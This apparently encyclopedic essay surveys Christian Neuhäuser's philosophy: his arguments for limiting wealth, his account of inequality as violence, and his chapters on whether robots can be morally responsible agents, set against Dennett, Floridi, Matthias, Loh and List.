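In the 2023 chapter, Neuhäuser's concern is largely with inequality rather than wealth itself. A cap on wealth matters there because it reduces inequality, and if everyone became equally rich, nobody's standing would suffer. In the 2018 book, he also suggests that a society can be too rich as a whole, for instance because of what its production does to the climate, and that an equal distribution would not solve that problem. Robeyns (2022), in *Why Limitarianism?*, credits the book with reasons against extreme wealth that go beyond the usual worries about inequality.

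Neuhäuser argues that taking money from the rich can help poorer people even if nobody receives it, because their standing may improve when the gap shrinks. This is his reply to critics of equality, who often suspect its supporters of envy and object that such a measure makes society more equal but seems to help nobody. The worst-off might reasonably choose a slightly lower income in exchange for better standing, without any envy.

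Neuhäuser questions whether the rich deserve their money. He asks whether a head doctor on 270,000 euros a year does ten times as much as a nurse, or has ten times the talent or needs. If not, the doctor probably just has a better bargaining position. In 2023 he adds that achievements always depend partly on luck, because each society rewards different talents.

A ban on wealth would also take away property that may be part of how a rich person sees himself. This is a difficulty for Neuhäuser because he thinks dignity protects people's individual personality and life story as well as their ability to reason. According to Preusche, he answers that people would still have property rights below the limit, and that the dignity of the poor outweighs rich people's attachment to their status.

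The best-known defence of wealth is that people need the prospect of it to work hard and invent things. Neuhäuser's 2016 paper "Das Anreizargument in Wirtschaftsethik und Gerechtigkeitstheorie" is about this incentive argument. In the 2018 book, as Preusche reports, he replies that people also work because they enjoy it, out of a sense of duty, or because they want to do things well. This is plausible for surgeons and scientists, but less so for someone deciding whether to put her savings into a risky new company. In 2023 Neuhäuser leaves more room for incentives, since people could still earn more between the two limits by being more productive. He also concedes in the earlier book that today's economy may depend on the pursuit of wealth and that capital could move abroad, which is why he wants his reforms to proceed slowly.

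Preusche, who works on ethics for a church-related foundation, praises the book as a substantial contribution but isn't convinced by its argument about investment. Neuhäuser holds that a prosperous society saves enough to finance investment even if no one in it is rich. Preusche objects that banks demand very high collateral for large loans, which smaller companies often can't provide. This is a serious practical problem that sufficient total savings don't solve.

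Preusche also doubts that the pursuit of wealth is a structural problem. He asks whether a few very rich people can determine what everyone else buys, and cites research showing that the brain responds strongly to the prospect of money. He suggests that perhaps one should also appeal to the rich to be modest. The brain research does little to settle the question, since people may have a natural taste for money and still live in a society that encourages it.

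### Violence without culprits

Neuhäuser's latest book on the subject, *Gewalt der Ungleichheit* ("The Violence of Inequality") (Neuhäuser, 2025), appeared on 14 May 2025. It goes beyond money to nine kinds of inequality, including those of gender, disability, education, ascribed race and nationality. He argues that some of them are violent. By violence he means an injury to a person's body, mind or identity that the person experiences as overwhelming, whether or not anyone intended it. He was sceptical of this idea at first, but changed his mind after reading many accounts by people who had suffered discrimination and contempt.

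He thinks even differences that look natural can become social inequalities. His example is height. Children in poor parts of Brandenburg are shorter on average than children elsewhere in Germany, which he attributes to poorer food and medical care. Height then affects people's chances. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, require applicants to be at least 163 centimetres tall, although shorter people can now take a test to prove their fitness.

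Because Neuhäuser defines violence by what the victims experience, violence will often have no perpetrator, since many people and institutions may each act peacefully but together cause the injury. He warns readers not to look for culprits, because this only demonises fairly innocent people. Yet he also argues that violence in self-defence can be legitimate under strict conditions. If nobody is attacking the victims, it is hard to see whom they could defend themselves against. Non-violent resistance, which he discusses as the alternative, doesn't have this difficulty.

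The warning against hunting for culprits fits his work with Christian Seidel on moralism, which is moral criticism that is out of place or goes too far. They edited a collection on it, *Kritik des Moralismus* (2020), and then wrote a short book, published in 2022. Neuhäuser had already touched on the problem in 2018, when he discussed effective altruism, whose followers try to do as much good as possible, in some cases by earning a lot and giving most of it away. He wrote that demanding this of everyone could itself be a kind of "moralism" that disrespects people's dignity, because dignity includes being able to live by one's own idea of a good life. The rich can make the same objection to demands on them. Neuhäuser largely avoids the problem by criticising tax laws and economic structures instead of rich people's characters. But he also says that the rich do wrong when they keep surplus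 money that could help others, and it is difficult to say that without moralising.

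## How did he come to write on robots, and what does he argue?

Neuhäuser published the first of his three chapters on machines in 2012, a year after his book on companies. The book argues that a company can be a moral agent without having a mind of its own, which naturally raises the question of whether a robot could be one too. The last of the three chapters cites the book. It seems fairly safe to infer that his work on companies led him to robots.

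### Three chapters in four years

Lawyers edited the first two volumes he wrote for. "Künstliche Intelligenz und ihr moralischer Standpunkt" ("Artificial intelligence and its moral point of view") appeared in *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* (2012), a collection edited by the law professor Susanne Beck. The title echoes his book, in which a company has to meet two conditions, one of which is being able to take up the moral point of view.

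"Roboter und moralische Verantwortung" ("Robots and moral responsibility") followed in Eric Hilgendorf's *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral* (2014), the third volume in a series on robotics and law that Hilgendorf edits with Beck. Other contributors to the collection wrote about safety at work and automated driving. Lawyers have a practical interest in Neuhäuser's question because courts have to decide who is liable when a machine injures someone.

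He wrote the third chapter, "Some Sceptical Remarks Regarding Robot Responsibility and a Way Forward", in English for the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015). The book brings together philosophers who study how people act together and engineers and computer scientists who build machines that work with people. Neuhäuser's chapter is in the part on cooperation between humans and machines. It opens with a scene from the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which a commander talks about a crew member who turned out to be a machine, and asks whether one could love a machine. Neuhäuser asks whether one could hold a machine responsible, which he thinks matters in practice because robots increasingly act on their own.

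### Why the robots of 2015 fell short

He starts from six conditions for being a person that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in 1976. A person must be rational. Others must be able to make sense of its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and they must treat it as a person. It must be able to treat them the same way. It must use language, and it must be conscious of itself in a special way, which for Dennett involves being able to reflect on its own desires and reasons.

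The early conditions are easier to meet than they sound. A chess player facing a computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and for Dennett this is enough to say that the computer has beliefs and desires of a sort. The later conditions are much harder to meet, and Neuhäuser concluded that there was no reason at the time to see robots as responsible agents.

His notes to the chapter show what he expected of language. An animal's signals have content in a sense, as when a monkey's call warns others of a leopard. But human speakers refer to things in a particular way, and this can matter a great deal. For example, Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, and the logician Charles Dodgson were the same man. A speaker can use both names correctly without knowing this, so the names differ in meaning even though they refer to the same person.

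In the notes, Neuhäuser also mentioned two chatbots. One was Cleverbot, a free program that anyone could talk to online. He remarked that it wasn't very difficult to see that it was not human if one already knew it was a machine. The other was Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a teenage boy from Ukraine. Neuhäuser wrote only that it was said to have passed Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human being in written conversation.

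### Weaker kinds of moral agency

Perhaps a robot can be a moral agent in some lesser sense. Neuhäuser considers three proposals of this kind.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen make moral agency a matter of degree, depending on how autonomous a machine is and how sensitive it is to values. Loh (2019) explains their scale with examples in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*. An autopilot has only "operational" morality, because its designers and users still control it completely. A few systems reach "functional" morality, which means they can assess a moral problem and respond to it themselves. Wallach and Allen's example is MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on medical ethics. Such a program only has to work as if it understood morality the way a person does, and they don't claim that it actually does.

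In 2006, the American philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels of ethical agent. The first level consists of machines whose use has ethical consequences, and the second of machines that engineers have designed to be safe or honest. Machines at the third level represent ethical considerations and reason about them. Moor reserved the highest level for full ethical agents like adult humans, who have consciousness and free will.

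In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further, arguing that a system counts as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. In their view, such an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or harm. They separated moral agency from responsibility, so a program could be a source of evil without being to blame for it.

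Neuhäuser argues that all three proposals fail, at least for the robots of his day, because they underestimate how practical morality is and how often reasonable people disagree about it. The second point is clearest in an example Loh (2018) uses in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* to illustrate Wallach and Allen's view. A self-driving ambulance is taking a badly injured girl to hospital when another girl steps into the road. Braking suddenly would kill the patient, and driving on would kill the pedestrian. Thoughtful people will disagree about this case and give each other reasons, whereas the ambulance will do whatever its program leads it to do and cannot answer objections.

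This is a good reason not to blame the ambulance, but less clearly a reason to reject the three proposals, since none of them makes a machine responsible in the full sense. Engineers who want an ambulance to behave well still need to know how it can detect morally important facts, and Wallach and Allen's scale may help them whether or not "moral agent" is the right name for the result. But the name does some harm if it encourages people to blame the machine instead of whoever chose its rules.

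Neuhäuser disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about moral patients too. They think that being a moral agent and being a moral patient must be linked in some way. He thinks the two may depend on entirely different properties, such as rationality for agents and the ability to feel for patients. There could then be agents that are not patients, which is how he describes companies in his book. If a robot became rational without being able to feel, he could treat it the same way, as having duties but no rights of its own.

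### Acting for moral reasons

Misselhorn, who edited the volume, is one of the philosophers he argues with. According to Neuhäuser, she held in a 2013 paper that anyone who can act for moral reasons is a moral agent. On this view, small children and animals that act out of sympathy would be moral agents, and robots could be too.

On the view Neuhäuser ascribes to Misselhorn, a dog that sees a child crying and lies down beside her may be acting for a moral reason, namely that the child is unhappy. Neuhäuser replies that a moral agent must also be able to ask whether its reason is a good one, because others may reasonably dispute it. Without this ability, he thinks, an agent acts only for reasons that happen to agree with morality. The dog, for example, would lie down just as readily beside a child who was crying because her parents had rightly refused her a third ice cream.

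People often act out of sympathy without thinking about it either, but Neuhäuser can accept this because he requires only that they be able to reflect on their reasons. His 2015 standard is harder to reconcile with his book's comparison of companies to small children, who learn to behave morally by following rules. By that standard, a child who can only follow rules isn't yet a moral agent, so if it is fair to blame companies, they must already be capable of more than the comparison suggests.

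### Robots in responsible groups

If robots cannot be responsible, some of the harm they do may seem to be nobody's fault. Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it a responsibility gap. The makers of a machine that keeps learning can no longer predict what it will do, so in his view it isn't fair to hold them responsible, but the machine can't be held responsible either.

Neuhäuser's "way forward" is to include robots in responsible groups without treating them as moral agents. Suppose a robot that hands out medicines in a hospital gives a patient the wrong dose. The robot is part of how the hospital treats its patients, so the hospital can answer for the mistake as its own, and nobody has to decide whether the robot meant well. The hospital can also be responsible for preventing the next mistake, even if no pharmacist or programmer did anything wrong. Neuhäuser probably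 had this forward-looking responsibility in mind too, since he cites David Miller and Iris Marion Young, who both wrote about how to distribute responsibility for putting things right.

The proposal fits organisations best. In his book, Neuhäuser held that a group can bear responsibility itself only if it has fixed rules and institutions. A hospital meets this condition, but a man flying a second-hand drone in the park does not form such a group with the drone and its manufacturer.

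Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, reject the idea that people and robots can together form a responsible agent. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they cite Neuhäuser's chapter for the view that robots in such "hybrid" groups would carry some responsibility for their part in what the group does. They answer that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either.

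This goes further than Neuhäuser does in his own summary of the chapter, where he says that robots can be part of responsible groups without being moral agents but doesn't give them a share of the responsibility. A member of a responsible group doesn't necessarily have a share. A state can owe compensation for a war, for example, and its citizens include babies, who are not at all to blame. If Neuhäuser thinks of robots in this way, he can agree with Hakli and Mäkelä that they are never partly responsible. Giving robots a share would fit badly with the rest of his argument, since he denies that they can do what responsibility requires.

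Their objection to hybrid agents still affects his argument, because he needs the group as a whole to be responsible. He could reply that in a case like the hospital, the group was already a responsible agent before it bought the robot.

Hakli and Mäkelä's main argument concerns robots on their own and is more sweeping than his. They draw on the American philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether someone is autonomous depends partly on how they came to have their values. If a scientist secretly replaces a woman's values overnight, she may still reason as well as anyone, but she is not acting autonomously. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering does something similar to robots, so even a robot with every ability that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of its history.

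Neuhäuser has reason to be careful with this argument. Founders and lawyers design companies too, often only to make money. If being designed rules out responsibility, the companies he considers responsible may not be responsible either. His own objection is safer for him because it depends on what a machine can do rather than on where it came from.

### Who is responsible for road traffic?

The idea of a responsibility network also comes from the 2014 chapter. Loh takes the term from Neuhäuser and develops it. Loh first used it in a 2017 chapter on autonomous cars, at the suggestion of co-author Wulf Loh. The details that follow are Loh's.

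Loh's main example is road traffic. Drivers, car owners, manufacturers, programmers, driving instructors, lawyers, pedestrians and the wider public all have some responsibility for it. No one could answer for the whole of it, but the responsibility includes many smaller tasks, such as getting people safely and quickly from one place to another or preparing children and new drivers for the moral problems they will face on the road. One can say quite precisely who should do what about each task. Loh's rule is that everyone involved is responsible to the extent that they have the necessary abilities.

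Loh analyses any responsibility by asking who is responsible, for what, to whom, towards whom and by which standards. Someone who steals a book, for example, is responsible for the theft to a judge, towards the book's owner and by the standards of criminal law. In a network, the same party can have several of these roles. A manufacturer may have to answer for a faulty brake but also be able to demand an answer from a supplier. Loh adds that networks are unusually large and that it is often unclear at first whether anyone in them has a definite responsibility. Climate change and the financial markets also involve such networks.

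Loh includes self-driving cars in the network, but not as responsible parties, since there are always people better qualified. Others can be responsible for the car, and perhaps even have responsibilities towards it. Loh calls such a car a moral patient, though only in a loose sense, because its value may be merely instrumental. Someone who scratches a self-driving car wrongs its owner, but not necessarily the car itself.

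German civil law already works a little like this, as Loh notes, crediting Rebecca Sieber. After an accident with an automated car, the injured person can first claim damages from the car's keeper. The keeper may then be able to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer from the company that wrote the software. The victim doesn't have to find out who made the mistake before receiving money. This closes a gap in compensation, but there may still be no one to blame if everyone in the chain was careful.

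A network also differs from the responsible groups in the 2015 chapter, at least by the distinction Neuhäuser drew in his book. A hospital has its own plans and can apologise for what it did. The people who use or regulate the roads have no common plan and nobody to speak for them as a whole, so responsibility has to lie with the people and organisations in the network, not the network itself.

### Why a company and not a robot?

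Someone who accepts that companies can be responsible may find it arbitrary to deny that machines can be, since companies aren't human either. Courtenage (2023) starts from this puzzle in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that both groups and machines could qualify as morally responsible agents. He suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of electronics. He applies the same three conditions to both: moral judgement, information and control.

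List argues that the people who build and run these machines aren't always responsible for what the machines do. He compares them to parents, who do a great deal to make a person who she is but don't normally answer for what she does as an adult. The people who design, approve or operate a machine are responsible for doing so carefully, but even if they have all been careful, the machine may still do something for which one would blame a human being. List is stricter here than Matthias, because he doesn't think a machine's unpredictability alone excuses its manufacturer. As with groups, the wish to fill a gap in responsibility doesn't make a machine responsible.

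The machine must therefore have the right abilities. Above all, it must be what Philip Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that others can challenge it with moral reasons and it can give reasons in return. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments that help them do this. List describes two methods for machines. Engineers can program moral rules into a machine, which makes it easier to check in advance that it will obey them, but moral rules are very hard to write down completely. Or they can train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes its behaviour harder to verify.

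Neuhäuser's point about disagreement is a problem for both methods. Someone has to choose the rules or the examples, and reasonable people would choose differently in a case like the ambulance. Learning one group's answers also doesn't teach a machine to discuss them with anyone else.

A company has employees who can do this on its behalf. When campaigners accuse a bank of giving away footballs made by children, somebody at the bank can read their letter, feel ashamed and argue for a new purchasing policy. A robot has no employees to do this for it, which probably best explains why Neuhäuser could accept responsible companies and reject responsible robots without contradicting himself.

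List discusses this difference and doesn't think it decisive. He accepts that a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can. But he cares whether the company responds, not how, and a machine might do so in another way. This seems right in principle, but we would need more evidence that a machine can respond to moral reasons, since everyone already knows that the people in a company can understand a moral argument.

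Until machines can do this, List wants regulators to let them make important decisions on their own only if a legal representative takes full responsibility. If engineers cannot realistically make a machine a responsible agent but people still want to use it, he suggests making its owners or operators liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. In practice this is close to Neuhäuser's proposal, because a person or organisation answers for what the machine does. The two may not disagree about the future either, since List did not claim that any existing machine was conversable and Neuhäuser limited his verdict to the robots of his time.

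Some of the premises behind that verdict look much weaker now. Today's language models converse fluently on almost any subject, so Neuhäuser's remark that one could easily see through Cleverbot no longer tells us much about machines in general. They can also explain why reasonable people disagree about the ambulance, defend either choice and change their answer in response to a good objection. This makes it hard to maintain that machines cannot take part in moral disagreement at all. Neuhäuser could still ask whether a model is weighing reasons of its own, and whether the reasons it gives guide what it does. He would have some grounds for doubt if the model would defend the opposite view just as readily for the next user. He doesn't seem to have published anything on whether machines can be responsible since 2015. His current project on state surveillance involves algorithms, but his part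 of it concerns the duties of the technology companies.
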